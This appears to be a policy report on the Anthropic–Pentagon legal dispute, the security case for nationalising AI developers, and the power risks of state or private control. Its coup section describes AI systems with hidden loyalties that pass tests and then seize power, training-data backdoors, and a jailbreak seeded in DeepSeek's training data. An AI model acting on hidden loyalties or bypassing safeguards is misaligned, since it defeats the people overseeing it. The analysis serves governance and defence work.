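Courts usually defer to the executive on national security because officials know more about threats and answer for mistakes. Lin accepted this but still required some evidence for the Pentagon's conclusion. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also gave weight to the government's other dealings with Anthropic. In April, while government lawyers were describing Anthropic as a danger, White House officials were discussing how to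 work with the company on its Mythos model.

The government could answer that using Mythos to find flaws in software requires less trust than using Claude to fight a war, because engineers can check each flaw the model finds. But Lin wrote that the government had submitted no evidence explaining the collaboration.

The D.C. Circuit's majority considered it the defense secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judges Katsas and Rao had questioned at the hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Their doubt was reasonable, since judges are poorly placed to predict how a model will behave in battle, but they can still check whether officials took the steps that Congress required.

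Lin found that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedures. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, provided it instead. Hegseth told congressional committees that milder measures were unavailable without discussing any, although the 2010 law required him to.

The courts also differed over whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the Pentagon acted. Lin held that the constitutional right to due process entitled an American company to that chance, because the Pentagon had shown no urgency and Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about access to deployed models. She relied on an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit had required advance notice for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". In Anthropic's case,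 the D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards were enough.

The 2018 Act does allow such a delay if the need is urgent. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which makes the urgency harder to believe. The Pentagon could reply that it was at war and could not replace the model immediately.

### The request for a rehearing

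On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions and with Lin's ruling.

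By 20 November, the court had not announced whether the full court would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally cancel the September judgment while it reconsiders.

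Until then, the government has a clear reason to prefer the 2018 Act, because its definition is wider and only one court can hear challenges. Lin's ruling would not prevent a defense secretary from using that Act against another developer. The ruling offers more protection against orders like those of 27 February, which covered far more than the Pentagon's own purchases.

### Refusing to buy and taking over

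Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers. Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, and the company had never claimed a right to sell Claude to the armed forces. She also rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims, that Trump had no power to tell every agency to stop using its products. Anthropic had relied on the 1952 steel seizure case, but Lin found that the company had not shown that he had clearly exceeded his authority.

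The D.C. Circuit's willingness to let the Pentagon exclude a supplier is weak evidence that it would let a president take one over. A government that refuses to buy from a company leaves the owners with their property and their other customers, whereas Truman took over the steel companies' mills. The case is almost as weak as evidence about compulsion, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the DPA, and no judge had to decide whether he could force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits.

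The power to exclude a company can still give the government considerable control over it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A contractor that sells mainly to the armed forces might have to accept almost any terms. Anthropic could refuse because most of its customers are civilian, and the government told Lin that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. But her injunction was protecting Anthropic by then, so the growth does not show that the company could have survived Hegseth's original order.

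## Would nationalisation make AI development safer and more secure?

Suppose Congress passed a law to nationalise the frontier developers and paid their owners a fair price. The country would be better off only if the models became harder to steal or sabotage, researchers got more time to make them safe, development kept most of its speed and staff, and rival states' responses did not cancel the gains. There is fairly good evidence about theft, but little about almost all the other conditions.

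### How well protected are the models?

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces veterans, former state hackers and AI company staff. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with some of the veterans, one of whom said an attacker could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The security chief thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year, during which a $2 billion site would be out of use. The Harrises estimated that preventing such an attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

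A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws at the company. One could have given an intruder access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said managers heard about both flaws but left them unfixed for months.

Outsiders can't check much of this because the Harrises named few of their witnesses and blacked out long passages. Former employees who volunteer to talk about bad security are also more likely than others to have a grievance, and several researchers told the Harrises that security had improved somewhat in the past year. Still, the claims are specific and come from people with very different jobs.

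The findings do not show that private ownership caused the weaknesses. A government that took over the data centre would inherit both the exposed component and the chips in its servers. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, chips that monitor a server and keep running when it is switched off. A spy who tampered with them at the factory could get into a government server as easily as a private one.

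*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of security, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. These levels have become the usual measure of this protection.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the protection required |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
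| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No network connection to the outside world, supervision of everyone who enters |

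RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at each of the higher levels, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, he would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent and eight about 0.4 per cent. These figures assume that the layers are independent. A trusted administrator who could open five of the eight would have only three left to get through, which would give him a 12.5 per cent chance of getting in.

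The 32 experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The government therefore has no existing SL5 site for frontier AI to which nationalised models could be moved.

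### Does the state have to own a developer to secure it?

A company left to itself will probably spend too little on security. In a proposal for IFP, a think tank, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, gives the example of a foreign government planting a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, which wouldn't hurt the developer's peacetime profits. Nevo also shares Aschenbrenner's worry that a company will fall behind its competitors if it alone pays for strong security. When Nevo wrote the proposal, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

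Companies also cannot provide all the necessary protection themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists isolated facilities at secure locations and counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators among the measures that only a government can supply. But it recommends a public-private partnership. A government can guard a company's buildings, vet its staff and warn them about spies without owning the company.

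Under Nevo's own plan, the government would own a few highly secure data centres but not the AI developers. It would run the centres through partnerships, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. The centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using secret software flaws and the passwords of real employees. Companies would have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found.

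Private nuclear operators in the United States must vet their staff and defend reactors against armed attackers, but a long-standing rule excuses them from defending against an enemy state, which is the government's job. Responsibility for AI security could be divided the same way, with developers responsible for stopping criminals and disloyal employees and the government helping to stop foreign intelligence services. The boundary would be less clear than at a reactor, because a disloyal employee may be working for a foreign intelligence service.

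Neither government agencies nor private companies have a reassuring security record. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data on military aircraft from American contractors. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the records of more than 21 million people from its own personnel office, including files from background checks. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

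A government owner could not build secure facilities much faster either. An expert told the Harrises that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft written with frontier laboratories and government partners, covers the requirements that take longest, such as construction and hardware, because work on them has to start now if SL5 is to be possible by 2028 or 2029. The government could shorten the wait by speeding up permits or prioritising orders for parts, but it can do both for a private company. A takeover would also distract managers and unsettle staff when spies had most reason to target the company.

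Government ownership makes it easier to deal with a company that obeys a rule only on paper. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that executives expected at most a minor penalty for bad security. An owner can stop work immediately, whereas a regulator may have to gather evidence and go to court. But Congress could give a regulator the power to suspend a training run at once, as it has given nuclear inspectors similar authority over reactors. If it did, the case for ownership would rest on the claim that companies would still deceive or outmanoeuvre the regulator.

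### One project or several?

A government could own several developers and let them compete, but most plans for a national project would merge them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar expect a merged project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But they also expect it to attract earlier and more serious attacks. A very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

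The table uses invented numbers to show how these effects compare. It assumes that thefts from different companies are independent, although in practice one weakness in a shared supplier could expose them all.

| Invented case | Yearly chance of theft from each developer | Chance that a thief gets at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, weak security | 20% | 49% |
| Three companies under a strict compulsory standard | 8% | 22% |
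| One project, same attackers | 10% | 10% |
| One project, more determined attackers | 30% | 30% |

Merging is better in both cases than leaving three companies with weak security. Whether it is better than a compulsory standard depends on how much harder China would try to steal the weights, which nobody knows. Forethought adds that merging is more likely to keep the weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to.

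The effect on safety work depends on how long a developer can pause without losing its lead. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and nine months ahead of China. If it stops for three months to deal with a dangerous flaw, the competitor overtakes it. A merged project could stop for almost nine months and stay ahead of China. This is the best safety argument for merging, but a law that made every American developer pause together would allow them the same amount of time.

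Merging the American developers might also change their nine-month lead over China. Pooling their chips would speed up the American project, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might respond by merging its own developers. If that cut the lead by four months, the American project would have only five months to spend on safety. Officials who had justified the project as the way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

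Competition can also improve safety. Companies look for faults in each other's models, and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than their competitors. Forethought concedes, however, that the bad effects of competition may persist because good regulation is hard to write. But a government that can't regulate five companies well may not be able to run one enormous project well either. It is therefore unfair to compare an excellent national project with the regulation Congress has actually passed, or excellent regulation with a typical government computer project.

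Another argument for merging developers into a single project is that fewer attempts would mean less risk. If each of five developers had a 5 per cent chance of building a system that nobody could control, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23 per cent. A single project with the same caution would reduce the risk to 5 per cent. Some people favour merging for this reason and welcome the delay it would cause, but that delay contradicts the claim that nationalisation would help the United States go faster.

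Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's, below 10 per cent. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that most of the 12 current and former AI company researchers it asked put the chance of losing control of superintelligence between 10 and 80 per cent. Someone who shares those researchers' view has more reason to accept a concentration of power in return for time, provided the project would use it.

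To make nationalised AI development safer and more secure, the Harrises would reserve computing power for research on controlling AI, require several leaders with different responsibilities to approve risky training runs, and let researchers bypass their managers when raising concerns. These are good ideas, and a regulator could demand them all from a private company. But the Harrises' project would also develop AI to disrupt rivals' programmes, which would give its leaders a military reason to keep developing some of the most dangerous capabilities.

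### Would the researchers stay?

A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half the researchers at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Ordinary vetting for secret work could exclude much of the staff. The Harrises describe checks on family and travel, continuous monitoring, and inspection of personal phones. They would speed up clearances and use an existing programme through which national laboratories hire foreigners. They also want new sites far from cities. Some researchers would refuse to move there, but the Harrises think many of the best would accept it because they see the work as a calling.

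High security has these drawbacks whoever owns the laboratory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to research ideas and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A new training method can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so a company has to limit what its researchers tell each other. Stopping the most capable states from stealing ideas could require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work. A laboratory that adopted all these measures would lose some of the exchange of ideas that made it productive.

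Nationalisation would create a new security risk if it cut pay, because researchers who left would take their knowledge with them. Schneier and Sanders would align researchers' pay with the civil service and let those who object go elsewhere. Researchers told the Harrises that a single idea, explained in ten minutes, could make training ten times more efficient. If a takeover drove 50 researchers with such knowledge to foreign companies, they might reveal more secrets than the spies it was meant to stop. The government could match their salaries to keep them. It could also forbid them to disclose secrets, but it would struggle to prove what a former employee had said in a ten-minute conversation.

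Most of the energy and security specialists the Harrises consulted, including some officials, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, because they thought it could not move people and money quickly enough. The Harrises would probably put the Energy Department in charge, but limit it to general supervision and to monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Investors would continue to pay for much of the rest and receive some of the profits, because the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. So even people who want the government to prepare for a national superintelligence project don't recommend that it replace the companies.

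### How would China respond?

The United States could not hide a national project. Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that its electricity use would reveal it, and intelligence specialists warned that spreading the computers over several sites would leave the links between sites too exposed. The Harrises expect China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project. China might begin by quietly delaying deliveries of the transformers and generators that American data centres buy from Chinese factories.

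Supporters of nationalisation reply that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same response. That seems right if the system is nearly finished, but a government takeover would alarm Beijing much sooner, because Congress would debate it in public long before the project had anything to show. Chinese analysts already tend to treat American developers as part of the state, and nationalisation would make that true. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan as one possible reaction. A blockade would cut the project off from the factories that make most of its advanced chips.

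The Harrises also want American agencies to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the beginning, because they don't believe defence alone can protect a national project. This would make retaliation by rivals more likely, which is a serious drawback of their version of the plan. A project limited to guarding its own models would provoke them less, but the veterans the Harrises interviewed doubted it would work.

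In 2025, no security professional consulted for *AI Security Priorities* took cooperation with China seriously. That judgement now looks dated, since Trump announced "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi in November 2026. Only governments can negotiate such an agreement, as the paper points out, but they can do so without nationalising AI developers. The United States, for example, agreed limits on nuclear missiles that private contractors had built.

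### Other arguments for public ownership

Several of the best-known calls for public ownership in 2026 had little to do with preventing the theft of model weights, and some would make theft easier. Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandon them, and to manage the companies' data centres like local water or electricity utilities. They hope the most important models would become open and transparent, and that developers would stop trying to replace people with AGI. If "open" means that anyone can download the weights, SL5 would have nothing left to protect. Their plan might benefit the public, but it would abandon the race that the security case assumes.

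In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman treats ownership of AI as a question of who rules. He wants to use the Defense Production Act to take AI from its owners without paying them, although that law no longer allows seizures and the Constitution requires compensation. He attacks Anthropic for supporting a draft law that would let the government block a model that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He unfairly presents this as permission for smaller disasters, but a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make everything below it acceptable. Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State", but taking it over through a defence law would embed it further.

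Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed 50 per cent stake would share the industry's gains, but it could do so without improving security, since owning shares in a company doesn't protect its models. A government could also secure the models without taking any of the investors' profits.

The public also has an interest in AI companies because their shareholders' liability is limited. Suppose a developer worth $400 billion causes $1 trillion of damage. Its shareholders can lose only $400 billion, and victims or taxpayers bear the other $600 billion. Public ownership might make managers more careful, but it would also leave taxpayers to bear the full $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance or stricter testing would deal with the danger more directly.

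Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, rejects all these proposals, from full ownership to profit-sharing. He argues that competition reveals which products and methods work, whereas under government ownership officials must decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is persuasive against Senator Sanders's plan, because a tax can share profits without putting officials on the board. It is weaker against the security case. Competition is good at revealing what customers want, but customers seldom know whether a foreign government has copied the model they use, and they may not care.

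### Alternatives to a takeover

The public AI developer that Sitaraman and Pascal propose would leave the existing companies private. It would need many AI specialists in government, who could also judge whether a company's security claims were true. This would have helped in the dispute over Claude, when the Pentagon depended on a supplier it said it couldn't trust. But a public developer would be one more target for spies and would not protect the private companies' models. Sitaraman and Pascal therefore combine it with regulation of private companies, though the rules they emphasise mainly concern competition and abuse of market power. Their plan would need an added security standard to protect against theft.

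Regulating AI developers as government contractors would target theft directly. The government pays private companies to develop secret aircraft and inspects their buildings and employees, but it doesn't own the companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would have to tell the government how they protected their weights and notify it before large training runs. Authorities should halt runs that broke the rules, and might punish those responsible. Intelligence agencies would help companies reach the highest levels of security. The arrangement could start with the most capable models and exempt ordinary products. Its weakness is enforcement, because if there are only four suppliers, an agency that needs all of them may overlook a failed inspection.

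Forethought suggests centralising only part of the work. One tightly restricted project would carry out initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Companies would still compete for customers, but fewer places would hold the most dangerous weights. Sharing would create new copies to defend, so the project would have to withhold any model whose theft would be disastrous.

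Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes keeping development in one or more companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares. The host government would set safety rules, strengthen corporate governance and reassure investors that it would not expropriate them. Bostrom argues that this is more practical than a new Manhattan Project if AGI is near, because companies, shares and property law already exist.

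Foreign shareholders would lose money if someone sabotaged the company, which might discourage their governments from trying. But a share of the profits would do little to reassure a state that feared military defeat. Wide ownership would also make it harder to meet SL4, which requires a developer to vet its investors. The company could sell shares that gave no access to its research or influence over its managers, though these would reassure foreigners less. Every serious proposal to nationalise the industry makes Bostrom's plan harder to carry out, because investors would doubt the promise not to expropriate them.

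### What each side would need to show

Advocates of nationalisation have to show that government ownership would make AI development safer or more secure than compulsory standards and government help could without it. The government could test this by having NSA hackers attack two sites built to the same standard, one publicly managed and one privately managed. It would also need evidence about staff, such as how many researchers would sign contracts to work at an isolated site under full vetting. A promise to use a lead over rivals for safety would be more credible if the law named the person who could order a pause and protected them from dismissal for doing so.

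Opponents of nationalisation have to show that private developers can reach SL4 soon and SL5 when it becomes necessary. Pointing to the failures of government is not enough, and neither are company statements. Better evidence would be a test in which skilled attackers with an employee's password failed to extract the weights, and a case in which a regulator stopped a profitable training run because the security was inadequate. If a developer was still failing such tests in 2028, after years of government help and the threat of real penalties, it would be hard to go on arguing that its owners should keep control.

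## Does state or private control concentrate more power, and who can check it?

A national AI project could protect its models from foreign spies and still be dangerous if its leaders used them against their own country. Forethought opposed merging the American developers mainly for this reason. Aschenbrenner worried more about private power, because he thought a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. Both assume that advanced AI would let a few people seize power without the help they have always needed from others.

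### Why rulers need people who can refuse

In March 1920, mutinous troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The army would not fire on them. But many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to pay him, and a general strike cut off power and transport. He gave up within days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out Yoon's order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law a few hours after it began.

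If AI ran the bank, the ministries and the power stations, they would have no workers to go on strike. If it also controlled the weapons, a ruler would not need soldiers. A government that drew most of its income from AI would also depend less on taxpayers.

People also decide independently whether to refuse an illegal order. If each of 20 officers has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will, and a single officer who refuses can warn everyone else. Twenty copies of the same model would probably all obey or all refuse.

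Human refusal is an unreliable protection, since soldiers have often massacred civilians when ordered to. A well-designed AI might refuse more consistently than a frightened conscript. The danger is that whoever controls its training also decides what it will refuse.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over an established democracy. They describe three routes:

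- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a general replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** The leaders of an AI project build systems that secretly serve them. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** Senior people in an AI project or the government keep superhuman skills in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design to themselves, and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

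A president and an executive could combine the routes, with the president supplying the legal authority and the executive the hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against such misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the best systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that no single developer's hidden instructions could affect all of it.

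Researchers have already demonstrated the simplest form of secret loyalty, a trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this a basic backdoor. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users bypass the model's safeguards. An insider who controlled the training data could plant a backdoor more easily.

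A model that schemed for its master in every situation would be far more dangerous than one that needed a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to do this, though they might acquire them soon. They also found that all the main defences were underdeveloped, including checks on training data and methods of searching a finished model for hidden behaviour.

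The other two routes depend more on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. No country has an army that could hold a capital without human soldiers. Anthropic's Mythos is the nearest thing to an exclusive capability so far, because it beats people at some hacking tasks. But no AI has designed a weapon that a small group could build in secret and use to defeat an army. These gaps make a coup of this kind unlikely in the immediate future and leave time to write rules before anyone is able to ignore them.

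### Could a company overpower a state?

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that banks, police forces and armies will need AI to protect themselves if AI can find weaknesses in software, commit subtle fraud and guide drones to their victims. For now they can choose among suppliers, because none of the leading American companies has been more than a few months ahead of the others.

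That could change if AI greatly accelerated AI research. If capability doubled every month, a company three months ahead would have a model eight times as capable as its rival's. Defenders might then have to rely entirely on the leader's AI, even for protection from the leader or, as Cotra warns, from that AI itself.

The company could exploit this position by selling the government a model secretly trained to serve the company or its chief executive. It could instead keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American armed forces.

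Governments can check private AI developers because they have physical power over them. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take Anthropic's best models off the market, and police can enter a data centre. But officials would hesitate to switch off a model that ran their own networks and weapons. They could more easily stop a company that tried to arm itself, because it would need factories and materials, which are hard to hide.

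One of the two remedies Cotra suggests is to make companies sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it, so that none could build a secret lead. This would have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos to criminals as well as banks, so a workable rule would have to restrict who could buy such models. Customers would also need enough computing power. If a company ran ten million copies of a model and its customers could afford only one million between them, the company would still be far ahead, even with equal access to the model.

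The other remedy is to require companies to build models that obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them to do otherwise. Both remedies need an outside party to verify that companies comply. Cotra is less keen on trying to keep several companies evenly matched, because a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe.

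One of Cotra's readers, Linch, replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, and that the executive branch might then decide what values the most advanced AI should have.

### Three ways to arrange control

| | One state project | One dominant company | Several companies under public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could abuse it | The president or the project's managers | The chief executive or a few insiders | One company's insiders, or the officials who enforce the rules |
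| Power they already have | Armed forces, police, prosecutors | Money, computing power, dependent customers | A smaller share of either |
| Who could stop them | Voters, Congress, courts | Government, courts, the board | All of these, and rival companies |
| How the checks could fail | Secrecy and loyal appointees | The state can't function without the company | Companies collude, or officials favour one of them |

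A state project offers the shortest path to a coup, because a president already commands the armed forces and needs only to remove the people who might refuse orders. Ownership would also let the government influence what people read, and a state that owned the most popular chatbots could shape millions of private conversations. The R Street Institute says that government control of information technology endangers freedom of speech, among other things.

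Voters can remove a president, but sometimes nobody can remove a chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 failed within days. A dominant company would be less dangerous than a state project at first because it has no army, but it could become harder to restrain once the state depended on it.

With several companies, more people could try to seize power, but each would be less likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of any project has a 5 per cent chance of trying. If there is one project and an attempt works 60 per cent of the time, the risk is 3 per cent. If there are five, and rivals and the government stop enough attempts that only 5 per cent work, the total risk is about 1.2 per cent. If 15 per cent work, the total risk is about 3.7 per cent, which is higher than with one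 project. Competition is safer only if the other companies' models are good enough to detect and resist an attempt.

Having several companies operate under public rules seems the least dangerous arrangement while the leading companies have similar capabilities. But if one company suddenly jumped ahead, it would become the dominant company Cotra fears. The rules would therefore have to specify in advance who else would get access to the new capabilities, and require companies to report such a jump immediately.

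### How secrecy weakens oversight

People outside the government and the companies need to be able to see whether public rules work. Security framing, which presents a question mainly as one of national survival, gives officials reasons to keep those people out. Federal testing of new AI models shows how this happens.

President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing made the method of measuring a model's hacking skill classified. It did not require secrecy for the wider framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and the government's access to models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House kept the framework secret too and would not say when companies would start using it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports.

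The companies taking part have read the document. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). A foreign spy can probably obtain a document that so many companies have read, so the secrecy mainly affects the public and smaller competitors. Critics on the left and the right asked the White House to publish the document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

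The civilian testing office has also become less open and less independent. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June the White House cited national security in telling the office to stop publishing its evaluations and to share the results only within the government. The office, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) confirms that it has stopped publishing its research, and adds that it has no permanent leader.

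In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Even if the White House simply wants its experts close at hand, a tester who answers to the president's staff will find it harder to fault a company the president likes, or to clear one he has attacked.

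Outsiders have had little success getting answers. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Two Democratic senators wrote to ask how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Individual senators can't compel a reply, but a committee can issue a subpoena, so the questions may become harder to avoid once Democrats control the House in January 2027.

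Judges often defer to officials on security, as the D.C. Circuit did over Anthropic, sometimes without seeing the evidence. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash. Officials said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the justices did not read it. When it became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment.

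Secret procurement hides the terms on which the government uses AI. The public learned much of what it knows about the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic only because the two sides had a dispute. Government contracts can also discourage criticism. In his memo on Anthropic, the Pentagon's Emil Michael treated the company's hostility in the press as a sign of security risk, so other suppliers might reasonably decide to say less in public.

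Private companies silence people too. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists revealed them.

### The case for secrecy and elected control

Secrecy can save lives. In the Second World War, the Allies read German military messages for years, an advantage they would have lost if Germany had found out and changed its ciphers. If testers published the prompts that make a model write attack software, criminals could use them before the developer fixed the problem.

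These are good reasons to withhold particular facts for a time, but not to keep the public from knowing which official makes a decision, how many days it may take, or how a company can appeal.

Defenders of state control can also point out that even a secretive government answers to more people than a company does. Presidents face elections and possible impeachment, Congress controls their budgets, and courts can block their actions. Freedom of information law covers federal agencies but not OpenAI. If somebody has to decide in secret whether a model is too dangerous to release, an official with a public duty seems a better choice than an executive who would profit from releasing it.

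This is a persuasive argument against leaving everything to companies, but it is weaker if voters and legislators can't find out what officials have done. It is also weaker when a president is in his second term and can't stand again. People outside the United States elect neither its president nor the heads of its companies, though American AI may affect them just as much.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

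The most basic safeguard is a law defining what officials may do and to whom. Without one, officials stretch older powers, as the Commerce Department did when it used export law against Fable. But Congress works slowly and may write the law so broadly that it settles very little.

An expiry date helps only if renewal does not become routine. The national emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents were still renewing it in 2025.

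Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and report to Congress. Those who cover the intelligence agencies can read classified files, so they are well placed to examine secret AI programmes. But a president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

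Outside auditors with security clearances could examine both companies and agencies, and would be harder to dismiss than officials. But a president could stop their work by revoking their clearances. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election, and suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at a private security company. Congress could reduce this risk by letting auditors who lose their clearances appeal to a court.

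Whistleblowers may be the only people who know about a secret loyalty. California's law on frontier developers protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Federal intelligence staff can take complaints to an inspector general, who passes serious ones towards Congress. But in 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's call to Ukraine's president, even though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. If AI took over most research and staff work, fewer people would be left to notice wrongdoing.

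A government could fill part of that gap by requiring a permanent log of every instruction that officials or executives give to the most capable models. Reviews of similar records showed that FBI staff had improperly searched a database of intercepted communications more than 278,000 times. However, those reviews came after the searches, and logs help only if someone reads them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend making logs tamper-proof so that an insider who corrupts a model cannot also delete the evidence.

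AI that refuses unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide. It could stop a plot in progress, which an inspector usually can't. But deciding what is unlawful is difficult, because a president's lawyers may declare an order legal and the courts may take months to rule otherwise. A model that waited for a judge would be useless in a missile attack, so the rule might have to cover only clear cases, such as arresting legislators or cancelling an election.

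The owner could also retrain the model to obey. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic makes it harder to persuade the government to adopt this safeguard, because the majority accepted a model's possible refusals as evidence of a supply-chain risk. Congress would have to specify that refusing a clearly illegal order does not count as a supply-chain risk.

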